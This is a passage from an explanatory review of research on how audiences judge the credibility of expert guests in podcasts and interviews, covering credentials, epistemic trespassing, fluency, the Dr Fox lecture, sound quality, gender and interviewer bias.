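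Nowak concludes that the title made people seem more expert, especially when they were unfamiliar, but no more honest or well-meaning. The evidence for an overall effect is weak because the analysis compared each rating with the same participant's average for all four people. Those four either all had the title or all lacked it, so this comparison removed any general difference between the two groups. The analysis can still test whether the title changed how much familiarity raised ratings, and it apparently did. For each additional point of familiarity on a seven-point scale, ratings of expertise rose by about 0.32 points without the title and 0.21 points with it.

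Participants also rated familiar scientists higher for integrity. They rated familiar women as more benevolent than unfamiliar women, but the reverse was true for men. Nowak measured familiarity by asking participants, because some had never noticed the well-known scientists and a few thought they recognised the invented ones. People who follow scientists in the news may differ from other people in many ways, so being well known may not itself have caused the higher ratings. The false recognitions suggest that a guest can seem familiar to someone who has never seen them.

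In another of Nowak's experiments, 200 people judged the credibility of short science videos. The source's familiarity and reputation affected their judgments, but the number of likes did not, which fits the small effect of social media followers in the biographies. Popularity may still help indirectly, because listeners are more likely to have already seen a widely followed guest. Civic Science Media, reporting on a survey about publicly visible scientists, notes that people easily assume that anyone who talks about science in public is a scientist.

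### Is it enough to call someone an expert?

Some hosts call a guest an expert or a scientist without giving any credentials. An experiment by Rodrigo Reyes Cordova suggests that even this has some effect. *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study, which was published in *Public Understanding of Science*. Reyes Cordova showed 1,054 US adults four claims, about immigration and crime, taxation, genetically modified food and climate change. Depending on the group, each claim was attributed to an expert in a named field, an unspecified "scientist" or no one.

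On average, people rated the four claims as modestly more accurate when any kind of expert made them, and the effect was clearest for two. Liberals and conservatives both rated the claim that taxing corporations and the rich reduces government income as more accurate when a named kind of expert made it. Conservatives also rated the claim that humans cause climate change as more accurate when it came from an environmental or agricultural scientist. Liberals rated the climate claim the same with or without a source, perhaps because most of them already accepted it.

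The expert's field made no consistent difference. Reyes Cordova grouped economists with agricultural scientists, and sociologists with environmental scientists, and expected people's politics to affect which group they favoured. Conservatives said they trusted the first group more, but they did not judge its claims to be more accurate. The sample was not representative of the country, and four claims are too few to support a general rule. Still, the results suggest that an audience can credit a guest with expertise without thinking much about the guest's field.

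Being a scientist may count for less on a contested question. *Public perceptions of trustworthiness and authenticity towards scientists in controversial scientific fields*, by Schug, Bilandzic and Kinnebrock, reports a survey of 1,007 people in Germany. Respondents considered scientists working on controversial subjects such as COVID-19 or climate change less trustworthy than both scientists in less controversial fields and scientists whose field the survey did not name. Audiences may therefore trust a guest introduced as "a scientist" more than one introduced as "a climate scientist", even though the second description is more informative.

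### Can people spot a feigned expert?

In *However I Judge it*, Biermann and Taddicken (2026) studied how laypeople judge feigned experts, people who present themselves as experts without having the relevant expertise. They interviewed 33 people about genuine YouTube videos on COVID-19 that featured both real and feigned experts. The interviews used the think-aloud technique, in which participants say what they are thinking as they watch.

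All 33 participants said it was crucial to mention the speaker's background, such as credentials or an affiliation. They also compared each speaker with their own idea of how a scientific expert looks and behaves. Feigned experts often did not match this idea, and participants generally trusted them less than the real ones. Some feigned experts still made a good impression, especially when a mention of their background was combined with a suitable appearance or scientific jargon.

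The participants seem to have caught many of the feigned experts because those speakers did not behave like scientists, but a more careful performer could. The same test could count against a real expert who does not look or talk like a stereotypical scientist. Participants thinking aloud for a researcher also probably pay more attention than someone listening to a podcast while cooking. With 33 interviews, the study is better evidence of which cues people use than of how often they are right.

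Feigned experts can also borrow credentials from other people. In *Identifying fake experts*, van Eck, Hameleers and van der Goot examined how fact-checked misinformation about climate change and COVID-19 used experts. They found that credentials were only part of how these texts used expertise. Writers also quoted experts selectively and cited people speaking outside their fields. Earlier research that they review describes other tactics, such as listing many supposed experts or linking a claim to a genuine expert who never agreed to support it. Checking that a named professor exists would not expose a false quotation, and a guest who cites absent colleagues can mislead listeners in the same way.

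### Real experts in the wrong field

A guest may have genuine credentials in a different subject from the one under discussion. Ballantyne (2018) named this problem in *Epistemic Trespassing*. Trespassers do not necessarily pretend to be experts. *Pseudoexpertise*, a conceptual analysis of people who falsely claim expertise, gives the example of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who has commented on philosophy without claiming to be an expert in it.

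Ballantyne's main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these treatments and concluded that they did not have the promised effects. Pauling responded by accusing the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his public campaign and made fortunes selling supplements.

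Pauling had outstanding credentials, but neither of his Nobel Prizes was good evidence about cancer treatment. Bystanders who trusted his reputation could easily have made a mistake that they would not have made with a less famous chemist. Ballantyne adds that the media encourage trespassing, in which experts make judgments outside their field, because journalists ask well-known academics about all sorts of subjects and the academics find it hard to refuse.

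Trespassers, experts who pass judgment in a field other than their own, lack that field's evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. A chemist who prescribes cancer treatment is clearly trespassing, but many important questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. To explain the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for instance, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether plastic particles in water make people ill is another hybridized question, involving chemistry, toxicology and epidemiology. Almost any guest interviewed about it will eventually have to trespass or decline to answer.

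Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and thinks each of them works only rarely:

- The other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This may be true of astrology, but outsiders are often wrong to dismiss a field they don't know well.
- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question. If it did, it would be odd for well-informed people in several fields to go on arguing.
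- The trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. They sometimes do, but the trespasser would still lack that field's evidence.

On the third defence, Ballantyne describes a classic experiment in which schoolboys shot at a target under water. Boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Their knowledge carried over to a nearly identical task, but moving from polymer chemistry to public health is a much bigger change. Ballantyne also cites psychological research suggesting that people who fail to transfer a skill often believe they have succeeded, so a trespassing guest's confidence may be sincere.

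Other writers are more tolerant of trespassing. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the boundaries between fields, and treats Ballantyne's argument as advice to keep to one's own field. Drawing boundaries is a real problem for hybridized questions, because a field could use them to shut out justified criticism. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that people with relevant skills and evidence can defend trespassing more often than most philosophers have thought, provided they know whose opinions to take seriously and give those opinions real weight. Pauling seems to fail this condition, because he dismissed the researchers who disagreed with him.

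Guests can help by making clear where their expertise ends. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, cites a guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken that experts who speak outside their field should say so whenever listeners might take them to be speaking as experts. Ballantyne mentions another option, making the claim conditional. The chemist could say that if toxicologists are right about the danger of the smallest particles, bottled water is a source worth worrying about. The chemist would then vouch only for the chemistry, and listeners would know which part to ask a toxicologist about.

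### Do audiences notice the wrong field or a vested interest?

Bromme and Thomm's experiment showed that laypeople can judge pertinence when asked to. According to WAMC, the researchers checked the answers for each text by using a large publication database to find which papers the original article had cited and which subjects those papers' journals covered. The students' ratings correlated strongly with this benchmark for every text, on subjects from climate change to X-rays. But university students probably know more science than most people, and nobody prompts a podcast listener to ask which field a question belongs to.

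van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, came closer to everyday conditions. They wrote 16 short news items, each about 50 words long, in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. The critic always had the same academic title as the scientist making the claim, but came either from the same field or from a different one. In one item, for example, the critic was either an evolutionary ecologist or a microbiologist. The critic also either had a vested interest, such as working for a producer of weight-loss pills, or had none that the item mentioned. The researchers ran the experiment with 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 other Australians.

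All three groups noticed the critic's field. The students rated the original scientist's trustworthiness at an average of 6.5 out of 10 when the critic came from another field and 5.8 when the critic worked in the same one. In the other two groups the difference was about half a point. Participants also believed the claim itself more when the critic was an outsider. But only those who did better on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning took the critic's field into account when judging the original scientist. The averages may therefore include many people who gave it no weight.

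A critic's vested interest had much less effect. Among the students, the original scientist's rating rose from 6.05 to 6.32 when the critic had a vested interest, and belief in the claim also rose slightly. In the other groups, neither changed by a statistically significant amount. The effect was weaker partly because people missed the information. When the researchers asked the last group about each critic, its members correctly judged the critic's expertise in about 14 of the 16 items, but whether the critic had a vested interest in only 12.

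People who noticed the interest did hold it against the critic. In the same group, critics with a vested interest scored 4.0 out of 10 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.0 for those without one. Coming from another field lowered the score more, from 5.5 to 3.4. But trusting the critic less did not restore these participants' trust in the person the critic had attacked. If listeners treat guests in the same way, learning about the filter company may lower their opinion of the chemist but leave them just as worried about their tap water.

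There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Some of the vested interests were financial, but others were only a commitment to a rival theory, which many readers would not consider a serious conflict of interest. Every news item also included a critic, so the experiments can't show how much doubt a compromised critic creates compared with no critic. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the views of Güngör and colleagues' participants, who counted financial incentives among the most relevant facts about an expert.

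Findings differ on how much an expert's field matters. Readers cared about a relevant degree in the biographies and about the critic's field in the news items, but in Reyes Cordova's experiment the field made no consistent difference. This may be because the mismatch was more obvious in some studies than in others. An environmental scientist and an agricultural scientist both sound as if they might know about the climate, whereas a classics degree is clearly no training for choosing stocks. Güngör and colleagues acknowledge that they chose stark contrasts, and that laypeople might consider a chemist such as Pauling "close enough" to give medical advice. Guests on real programmes are more likely to have a field close to the topic, as Pauling did, because few hosts would invite someone from a clearly unrelated one.

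### From a written biography to a live interview

Results from the biographies probably overstate how well a podcast audience would use credentials. The biographies stated weak points, such as short experience and irrelevant degrees, as plainly as strong ones. A host's introduction, which the guest may have helped to write, usually leaves these out. Listeners would have to notice that something was missing, which is much harder than reacting to a stated fact.

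The participants also had little else to go on. They read a few sentences about a stranger and immediately answered questions about that person's expertise. Podcast listeners hear the introduction once and may not form a considered opinion until they have listened to the guest for two hours, when they may have forgotten the details. In the experiments by van Antwerpen and colleagues, students answered a multiple-choice question straight after each 50-word item and still got only about 10.5 out of 16 right.

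In an interview, listeners also respond to the guest's voice, manner and opinions, which can reduce the influence of credentials. Güngör and colleagues found in a further experiment that agreement with an expert's view on abortion had more than twice the effect of the expert's qualifications. The figures for degrees and research experience therefore apply best when the audience does not yet know the guest's opinions, which is usually only in the first few minutes of an interview.

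Biermann and Taddicken's study is the closest to a real interview because its participants watched people speak. Participants relied on cues such as credentials and appearance particularly when they did not know the channel. Regular podcast listeners know the show, so many of them may rely on the host's choice of guest instead of thinking about the guest's credentials.

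## How much does the guest's way of speaking count?

After the introduction, listeners mostly have the guest's own speech to judge by. Some of it is useful evidence, because people who know a subject talk about it differently from people who don't. But listeners also respond to liveliness, confidence and even the quality of the microphone, which are much weaker signs of what the guest knows.

### What a few words reveal

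Bower, Han and colleagues tested how well people can judge a stranger's knowledge from a few written words (*How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, 2024). They quizzed 100 people on four subjects each, such as basketball or classic rock, and asked them to describe 12 pictures related to each subject. Another 160 people then read what two members of the first group had written about the same pictures and picked the one they thought had done better in the quiz.

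Judges who saw one description from each person, typically about seven words long, were right 65% of the time, and those who saw twelve from each were right 74% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time. The judges did well, since even someone who knew how both people had done on half the quiz questions could have predicted the winner on the other half only 79% of the time.

The most useful sign was specific detail that the picture did not show, such as the name of the author in a photograph. People who scored above 90% in the quiz made 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 for those who scored below 50%.

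Judges with little knowledge of the subject had trouble when the details were wrong. One person correctly recognised Stephen King but credited him with *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote. To see how judges treated such errors, Bower and colleagues fitted a model of their choices between two people, A and B:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + 0.32 × (nA − nB) − 0.36 × θ × (mA − mB)

Here n is the number of specific statements a person made, m is how many of them were false, and θ is the judge's own quiz score, from 0 to 1. One more true statement from A adds 0.32 to the log-odds of choosing A, which multiplies the odds by about 1.38. A false statement also adds 0.32 for being specific, but subtracts 0.36 × θ for being false. If the judge scored 90%, the false statement leaves A's odds almost unchanged. If the judge scored 50%, it adds a net 0.14, which raises A's odds by about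 15%.

That judge gave undeserved credit. When the researchers fitted a similar model to the actual quiz results, a false statement slightly lowered the odds that A knew more.

The chemist's claim that exposure to plastic particles is ten times too high is a specific statement of this kind. It sounds knowledgeable, and a novice would probably give the chemist credit for it even if the true figure were two or nobody had measured it. Only 14% of the specific statements in the experiment were false, and nobody had a reason to deceive the judges. A guest who invents figures might mislead novices far more often.

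### Why fluency is a weak sign of knowledge

A fluent speaker finds words easily and is easy to follow. Fluency is some evidence of knowledge, because people who use facts and examples every day can recall them quickly, while someone who is bluffing may have to stop and think. But many people who know little about a subject speak well, and some experts speak badly.

Suppose 80% of real experts and 60% of false ones speak fluently. In the earlier invented example, 40% of the guests whom hosts introduced as experts were real experts. Among the fluent speakers, that share would rise only to 47%, a much smaller gain than an independent endorsement gives.

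Fluency may be an even weaker sign of expertise on an actual show, because hosts like guests who talk well. If a host books only fluent speakers, fluency can't help listeners tell the experts from the rest. Practice also makes fluency less informative. An author promoting a book may have answered the same questions on twenty other shows, so a good answer to a new question is better evidence of expertise.

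Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue in a review that the effect of fluency depends on what people want to believe. People think better of an explanation that is easy to follow when it supports a conclusion they like, but may think worse of it when it supports one they dislike.

### The Dr Fox lecture

In the best-known experiment on style without substance, published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give a lecture in 1970 to teachers of health professionals on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to the statistics magazine Significance, the audience heard that he was Dr Myron L. Fox, a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann and an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour.

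*Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of forty years of research on the lecture, reports that the researchers wrote the script by filling a popular article on game theory with invented terms, contradictions and faulty reasoning. The actor delivered it with lively gestures and jokes, then took questions for half an hour. The researchers later showed a film of the lecture to two more groups, for a total of 55 people. All three groups rated it favourably, and Armstrong (1980) reports that nobody realised it was nonsense.

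The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Walker points out that over 90% of the audience said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but nobody asked them whether they had understood it. A commenter on the forum post *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* adds that an honest listener could give favourable answers to most of the questions, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, even if the lecture was nonsense. One listener wrote that the speaker had left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together, which may have been a polite way of admitting confusion. No comparison group heard the same script from a dull speaker or without the false biography, so the study can't show how much the actor's manner contributed.

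Ware and Reed Williams dealt with some of these problems in later experiments. They filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on a medical topic, covering many, some or few of the relevant points in either a lively or a flat style. Strømsø reports that students in the first experiment rated the lively lectures equally well however much they covered. But the students also learned more from the lively lectures than from the flat ones, as measured by a test afterwards.

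In 1982 Herbert Marsh and Ware reanalysed the ratings, separating those of the lecturer's enthusiasm from those of his knowledge. Liveliness affected the enthusiasm ratings, while content affected the knowledge ratings. When the researchers had given students a reason to concentrate, by promising them money for correct answers, only the content mattered. Most podcast listeners are more like the students who expected no reward, though someone about to buy a water filter may listen more critically.

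Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the original study with the original film. Several new groups of students enjoyed the lecture and rated it well, but most said no when asked whether they had learned anything. Strømsø points out that about 30% still thought they had. Students who already knew some game theory recognised that the content was meaningless, yet they too found Dr Fox engaging and entertaining. The replication suggests that a charming guest with nothing to say will please most of an audience and mislead a minority into thinking they have learned something, which could still be a very large number of people for a podcast with a million listeners.

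### Entertaining speakers and typical scientists

In the Dr Fox studies, people mostly rated a lecture. In *Why Are Scientific Experts Perceived as Trustworthy?*, Reif, Kneisel and colleagues (2020) asked 155 German-speaking adults to rate experts who really knew their subject. They used six one-minute clips about physics, four from television interviews with scientists and two from YouTube videos by professional science presenters. The television clips did not show the scientists' names or titles. Each participant saw one man and one woman, chosen at random, and rated both on seven-point scales.

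| Average rating out of 7 | Television interviews | YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 6.02 | 5.66 |
| Entertaining | 4.73 | 5.64 |
| Easy to understand | 5.30 | 6.34 |
| Typical scientist | 5.14 | 3.52 |

Viewers rated the YouTube presenters as more entertaining and much clearer, but slightly less expert. Ratings of integrity and benevolence did not differ significantly between the two groups. Across all the clips, people who found a speaker entertaining, clear or typical of a scientist also tended to think the speaker more expert. The YouTube presenters therefore gained from being entertaining and clear, but lost at least as much from not seeming like scientists.

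Some of the difference may come from age. The YouTube presenters were 31 and 34, while three of the four television scientists were 50 or older, and viewers rated older speakers higher for expertise. The television scientists also wore formal clothes and sat opposite an interviewer in a dark studio, whereas the YouTube presenters dressed casually and spoke to the camera from a script. With only six real clips, the researchers couldn't separate these influences. Viewers also gave all their ratings at the same time, so those impressed by a speaker's knowledge may have rated that speaker as more entertaining too.

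A guest on a long podcast may benefit from both the standing of an interviewed expert and enough time to be amusing. Listeners who only hear the guest can't judge age or clothes directly, but they may still judge how typical the guest sounds.

### Easy explanations and obscure ones

Clear explanations help people learn, but they can also make people too sure of their judgment. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues showed this in 2017 by asking laypeople to read real science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and felt more confident in judging them. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

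Some of the extra confidence may be reasonable, since people can hardly assess an article they can't follow. But a popular account is easy to follow partly because the writer has left out the difficulties, and readers who don't know what is missing can't allow for it. When the chemist explains vividly how a bottle sheds particles, listeners may feel able to judge whether those particles cause disease, although they have heard almost none of the evidence.

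Incomprehensible statements can also impress people if they come from the right source. In an experiment that Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues reported in 2022, 10,195 people in 24 countries read meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the scientist's statements more credible on average. Overall, 76% of participants rated the scientist's statements at or above the middle of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's.

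This experiment shows that many people give a scientist the benefit of the doubt when they don't understand what the scientist means, but it can't show that obscurity itself helps, because nobody read a clear statement for comparison. Armstrong went further and proposed that obscure language can raise readers' opinion of an author's competence, provided the author seems legitimate. Reif and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Once they allowed for differences such as video format and how typical of a scientist each speaker seemed, viewers who found a speaker easier to follow tended to rate that speaker as more expert. The clearest speaker got the lowest average rating for expertise, but he also seemed least like a typical scientist. A guest generally seems better off being clear, though a respected one may lose little by being obscure for a few minutes.

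### Confidence and mistakes

Listeners tend to believe confident speakers, which is reasonable up to a point because people are often more confident about things they know. How useful a guest's confidence is as a cue depends on calibration, meaning how well that confidence matches the guest's accuracy. A well-calibrated guest who is 70% sure is right about 70% of the time, while an overconfident guest who claims to be certain may be right only half the time.

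In a 2007 study of calibration, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in an invented court case. Confident witnesses seemed more credible at first. But when a witness turned out to be wrong about a detail, they lost more credibility if they had been sure of it. Afterwards, a witness who had expressed doubt about the mistaken detail could seem more credible than one who had been confident throughout.

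People can punish overconfidence in this way only if they find out about the mistakes. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun compared advisers who differed in confidence and accuracy. When participants could see how accurate the advisers had been, they gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. When an adviser sounded confident, participants were also less willing to pay for the record that might have revealed the adviser's mistakes.

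A podcast interview is usually closer to the second situation. If a toxicologist finds an error in what the chemist said, the correction may appear a week later, where few of the original listeners will see it. A guest who cares only about persuading this audience therefore has a reason to sound certain, while one who expects knowledgeable critics to respond in public has more reason to be careful.

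### Admitting doubt

An honest expert on a contested question has to admit some uncertainty. Doing so often reduces the audience's trust only slightly, although many experts worry about losing it. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In some versions of a news item, they added that a figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the item expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

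The effect of admitting uncertainty depends on what the expert is uncertain about. In a 2020 review of experiments on uncertainty in science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges and probabilities usually did no harm and sometimes helped, whereas news that experts disagreed tended to have negative effects. This is awkward for guests on contested questions, because they ought to mention disagreement among experts. The chemist could probably say that exposure is between two and twenty times too high without losing much trust, but admitting that half of all toxicologists reject the whole idea would be riskier.

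Admitting a flaw in one's own work can make a person seem more honest, but not more competent. In a 2016 experiment by Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, people read a scientist's blog post about a flawed study. In some versions the blogger disclosed the flaw, and in others another scientist pointed it out. Readers rated the blogger's integrity and benevolence higher when the blogger disclosed it, but the flaw still lowered their opinion of the blogger's expertise.

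These experiments used short written texts. A guest who admits doubt in conversation may also hesitate or sound nervous, and listeners could react to that instead of to the admission. They may also react differently to "nobody knows" than to "I don't know", since only the second suggests that another expert might have the answer.

### Does a bad microphone make a guest sound less intelligent?

Sound quality is a poor cue to expertise because it depends mainly on the equipment and the connection. Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, tested whether it affects how people judge scientists. In their first experiment, according to USC Today, 97 people watched short extracts from two conference talks, one on physics and one on engineering. Each person saw one talk with good sound and the other with poor sound. When the sound was poor, viewers thought the talk was worse, the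 research less important, and the speaker less intelligent and less likeable. The second experiment used interviews from *Science Friday*, an American radio programme, and people again judged the researcher and the research less favourably when the sound was poor.

Poor sound may also make speech harder to understand, which would be a more sensible reason for a low rating. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl tried to rule this out in experiments published in 2025. According to their abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *Best not to buy cheap audio gear*, they made voices sound tinny, as on a cheap laptop microphone, while keeping the words equally understandable. Scientific American reported that more than 5,100 people took part. Participants judged speakers with tinny voices to be less intelligent, credible, employable and attractive as dates, even when the voice obviously came from a computer.

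The effect did not appear in a smaller replication. Barnstone (2025), in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, played the original recordings of a job application to 248 people and analysed the answers of 217. On average, listeners rated the applicant's likelihood of being hired at 68.4 out of 100 with clear sound and 66.5 with tinny sound, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of intelligence hardly differed either.

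The replication weakens the case for a large effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one. The original experiments found differences of 0.35 standard deviations for a human applicant and 0.43 for a computer voice. Barnstone's margin of error ran from about three points in favour of tinny sound to nine in favour of clear sound, which is compatible with the human applicant result but probably not the computer voice result. Barnstone suggests that years of video calls may have made people more tolerant of bad sound. He did not ask about credibility, the judgment that matters most for an interview.

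A warning may not remove the bias where it exists. In *Dialing in to Digital Disruption*, Brown, McLennan and colleagues played recordings to people in a simulated court and told some of them beforehand about differences in sound quality or who was responsible for them. Those who were told still judged the poor recordings less favourably. If a host interviews one guest in the studio and a critic over a bad connection, the critic could therefore start at a disadvantage unrelated to the argument.

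### Do audiences trust women less?

Studies disagree about whether audiences give female experts less credit than equally qualified men. *Women Experts and Gender Bias in Political Media* (Ozer, 2023) found that they do in some conditions. Ozer showed 525 Americans pairs of invented headlines on opposite sides of six political issues, including birth control and drone strikes. A short byline gave each author's name and, in some versions, a job that suggested high or low expertise. Participants chose which article they would rather read.

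When the bylines did not mention expertise, people chose women 53.2% of the time and men 53.6%. Those figures rose to 61.3% and 66.5% when the author had a highly relevant job, and fell to 41.6% and 46.2% when the job was less relevant. So women gained less than men from strong credentials and lost more from weak ones. The gap was similar on issues that particularly affect women, and female participants showed the same pattern as male ones.

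Ozer ran a second experiment with 804 people in which one author wrote for Fox News, whose audience is mainly conservative, and the other for MSNBC, whose audience is mainly liberal. This time people chose men and women at nearly the same rate, because they cared much more about which side the author seemed to be on.

*The future might be female* (Bundi, Hanimann and colleagues, 2024) found no credibility penalty for female professors. In the study, 1,854 Swiss citizens rated the credibility of a professor quoted in a newspaper on the effects of climate change. The quotation was always the same, but the professor was either a man or a woman, in either environmental physics or sociology. The average ratings were 5.06 out of 7 for the women and 4.95 for the men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Female participants rated female professors higher than male ones, while male participants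 made no distinction.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ozer's participants chose between rivals on divisive political questions, whereas Bundi and colleagues' participants rated a single professor stating accepted facts. Someone may consider a woman credible but still pick the man when forced to choose. Bundi and colleagues say that most earlier studies of gender and competence found some discrimination against women, although a recent study of experts in the media found none.

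Neither experiment let people see or hear the expert. Reif and colleagues' experiment did, and viewers rated men and women about equally for expertise. Women were rated slightly higher after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and how entertaining each speaker was. But the speakers were three men and three women, all talking about uncontroversial physics, so the result is weak evidence of how an audience would treat a woman who defends a disputed claim for two hours.

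## How does the host change the audience's opinion of the guest?

Experiments suggest that an interviewer's reactions and questions can change an audience's opinion of a guest even when the guest behaves identically. The host of the microplastics interview decided that the chemist was worth two hours, wrote the introduction, reacts to the answers and chooses which ones to follow up. But the host knows no toxicology, so the host's opinion of the chemist's claims is hardly evidence of whether they are true.

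### The invitation and the introduction

In a 1948 essay, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton argued that attention from the mass media raises a person's standing, an effect they called status conferral. They said audiences reason in a circle, assuming that people who matter get attention and so anyone who gets attention must matter. One of their examples was the testimonial advertisement, in which a prominent person praises a product and both look more important as a result.

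A podcast invitation may work the same way, even if the host didn't choose the guest carefully. A guest who was booked because a publicist suggested them or somebody else cancelled still gains importance from two hours of a famous host's attention. Earlier guests may help too. If a Nobel laureate appeared last week, this week's guest may seem to have similar standing. Lazarsfeld and Merton supported their idea with argument and examples, so we can't tell from their essay how large the effect is.

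The host then uses the introduction to show the audience in what way the guest is important. Roth (1998), in *Who makes news*, studied videotaped British and American news interviews and found three standard reasons why interviewers describe their guests: to establish a guest's expertise, to set several perspectives side by side, or to challenge the guest's position.

Hosts can use the same fact for any of these purposes. The host mentioned the chemist's filter company in the introduction, where it sounded like an achievement. If the host had mentioned it just after the chemist said that present exposure was ten times too high, it would have sounded like a challenge. If the chemist had been on a panel with someone from the bottled water industry, the audience would have used it to tell which side the chemist was on.

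The wording of questions can also suggest what a guest knows. *Social epistemology in broadcast news interviews* (Roth, 2002) distinguishes questions that treat a guest as someone involved in the events from questions that treat the guest as a commentator. The chemist can answer from direct experience when the host asks how the filter company began, but can only comment on other people's research when the host asks what the particles are doing to children's bodies. Yet the two questions sound alike, and the second assumes that the particles are doing something.

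Roth studied what interviewers and guests say to each other but did not measure how audiences respond. Güngör and colleagues provide better evidence on audience response. Using biographies, they found that a few favourable facts about a stranger can raise readers' trust considerably.

### The media bias experiments

Elisha Babad, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, investigated whether an interviewer's manner alone could change viewers' opinion of a guest. *Perceived Epistemic Authority (Source Credibility) of a TV Interviewer* (Tikochinski and Babad, 2022) traces the research to 1999, when Babad reported that seven television interviewers all treated some guests better than others in their nonverbal behaviour, such as facial expressions and gestures. One of them had interviewed both candidates for prime minister before an Israeli election, for 90 minutes each, and had been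 friendly to one and hostile to the other. When 109 Americans who knew no Hebrew rated clips of this interviewer from both interviews, mixed together, their ratings for the two interviews were 2.6 standard deviations apart, a very large difference.

The Americans had clearly noticed the interviewer's preference, but this didn't show that the preference would affect anyone's opinion of the candidates. Comparing the original interviews couldn't show this either, because the candidates had also behaved differently from each other. Babad therefore made two films in which only the interviewer's behaviour differed.

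The guest in both films was really a geology professor in his sixties, whom the researchers had filmed in the same studio talking about non-political subjects. They combined this footage with friendly clips of the interviewer from one election broadcast or hostile clips from the other. Each film lasts about four minutes. Both use the same clips of the geologist, which total 147 seconds, and the interviewer appears for 83 seconds in each.

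The researchers told viewers that the guest was a politician in an election campaign. Viewers outside Israel heard the Hebrew but couldn't understand it, and Israelis watched without sound. Each person saw only one of the films and then rated how intelligent, genuine and humorous the guest seemed, among other qualities. Viewers rated him higher when the interviewer was friendly. This is the media bias effect, in which an interviewer's friendly or hostile manner changes viewers' opinion of the interviewee.

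According to Babad's first report of the experiment, *The psychological price of media bias* (2005), the effect came mainly from the hostile interviewer lowering the guest's ratings. If this also holds for podcasts, a warm host may raise the chemist's rating little above what a neutral host would produce, while a hostile host could lower it considerably. Most long interviews are friendly, so the gap between the two films probably overstates how much a typical host's manner matters.

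Babad also told some viewers the guest was a professor instead of a politician, and the effect was similar. This is the closest the experiments come to an interview with an expert, but the viewers knew of no credentials beyond the title, and they still couldn't understand anything the guest said, so they had no claims to judge.

*Media bias in interviewers' nonverbal behavior* (Babad and Peer, 2010), a meta-analysis of seven replications from different countries, found that the effect was consistent. Because the replications used the same basic materials, they show that different audiences react alike to this interviewer and this guest, but not how audiences would react to other people, especially as the interviewer's preference was unusually strong.

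It is still unclear why the effect occurs. Babad at first suspected a second-hand halo effect, in which viewers adopted the interviewer's liking or dislike of the guest and let it influence all their other ratings. The early experiments counted against this, because viewers liked the guest about equally whichever film they saw. But in the 2022 study, viewers liked the guest more with the friendly interviewer (an average of 3.50 out of 7) than with the hostile one (2.76), so Babad's first explanation may be worth reconsidering.

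### Which viewers does the interviewer sway?

In the 2022 study, Tikochinski and Babad showed the interview films without sound to 105 students in Israel. The guest's average rating was 3.91 out of 7 with the friendly interviewer and 3.55 with the hostile one, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. In Güngör and colleagues' experiment, mentioning recognition from peers in a biography also raised trust by 0.41 standard deviations, although the two experiments measured different things.

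The students also rated the interviewer on qualities such as being convincing, competent and trustworthy, and even handsome and healthy. Tikochinski and Babad combined these ratings into a score for perceived authority and split the students at the median. Only the half who gave the interviewer higher scores rated the guest differently depending on the film.

Another study suggests that education can protect viewers. Babad, Peer and Hobbs (2012), in *Media Literacy and Media Bias*, showed the films to 88 American high school students. Fifty-two were in a one-semester course in which they analysed news, advertising and film, and judged the credibility of websites and television news. The other 36 had not taken it. The table shows the guest's average rating in both studies.

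| Viewers | Friendly interviewer | Hostile interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the interviewer as an authority (out of 7) | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Did not see the interviewer as an authority (out of 7) | 3.73 | 3.74 |
| No media course (out of 9) | 4.76 | 3.91 |
| Media course (out of 9) | 4.11 | 4.30 |

The result for authority is plausible, because people have more reason to copy the reactions of someone they respect, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two halves of the sample only just reached statistical significance, and dividing students at the middle treats someone barely above it the same as someone at the top. The students also rated the interviewer and the guest in the same session, so their answers about one may have influenced their answers about the other.

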